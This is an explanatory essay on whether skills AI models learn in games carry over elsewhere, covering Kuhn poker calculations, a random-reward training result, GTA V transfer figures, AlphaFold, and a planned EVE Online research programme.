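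Kuhn poker is a plausible way to practise a kind of calculation that is useful elsewhere. Each player puts one chip into the pot, and suppose the opponent then bets another. The pot holds three chips, and the player must pay one to stay in. If the player holds the middle card and the opponent is bluffing with probability $q$, the expected gain from staying in is

$$3q - (1-q) = 4q - 1,$$

so the player should pay if $q$ is more than a quarter. A model that learns to reason like this could use the same steps in a probability question.

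Some of the gains in ViGaL and lmgame-Bench may have little to do with games. Both trained Qwen models, and in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that a Qwen mathematics model improved even when its rewards were random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were for correct answers. The training seems to have brought out abilities that the model already had. The best control would be to train the same model on the same game with random rewards. The link between each game and the type of problem it helped with is some evidence that ViGaL's gains don't come only from existing abilities.

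Results within games show how limited transfer can be. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 27 billion weights on generated tasks that involved moving around on foot. The model improved at those tasks and at some other types, and its success rate on tasks in the real GTA V rose from 15% to 23%. This is evidence that practice in a reconstruction can help in the original game, but the model still failed more than three quarters of the time.

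The experiments on reasoning tested written answers, so they also provide little evidence about physical skill. GTAGym's introduction presents games as a step towards agents that act in the real world, and Ouyang and colleagues have a similar aim for GameWorld. A robot has to cope with friction, worn parts and objects that break, which a game may leave out or simplify. To show that game practice helps, researchers would have to train two robots that are identical except that only one has experience from games, and compare them on the same physical tasks.

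Moufarek and Bolton likewise hope that what Google DeepMind's agents learn in games may one day help to solve real-world problems. They point to AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein structures, as an earlier success that built on its work with games. The researchers brought ideas and experience from games to AlphaFold, but the program learned from known proteins and didn't use the skills of the agents that played Go. What the researchers gained is a good reason for a company to do research on games, but it isn't evidence that an agent's own skill carries over.

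The company's EVE Online programme, announced with the game's developer, Fenris Creations, may eventually provide a better test of long-term learning. Thousands of people have shared EVE's single universe since 2003, forming alliances and running its economy. The research starts in an offline copy and then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which the rules can change, so an agent would have to notice when something it had learned was no longer true. The companies would consider bringing agents into EVE Online only once the technology is mature.

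The announcement in August 2026 gave no results for agents playing EVE. It described one product, a Gemini-based guide that uses real questions and answers from the game's help channel to help new players. Even an agent that managed an EVE corporation well for a year would mainly have shown that it can learn and plan in EVE. To show a wider benefit, researchers would have to give the agent an unrelated long task, such as managing a real company's supplies, and compare it with the same model before its year in the game.
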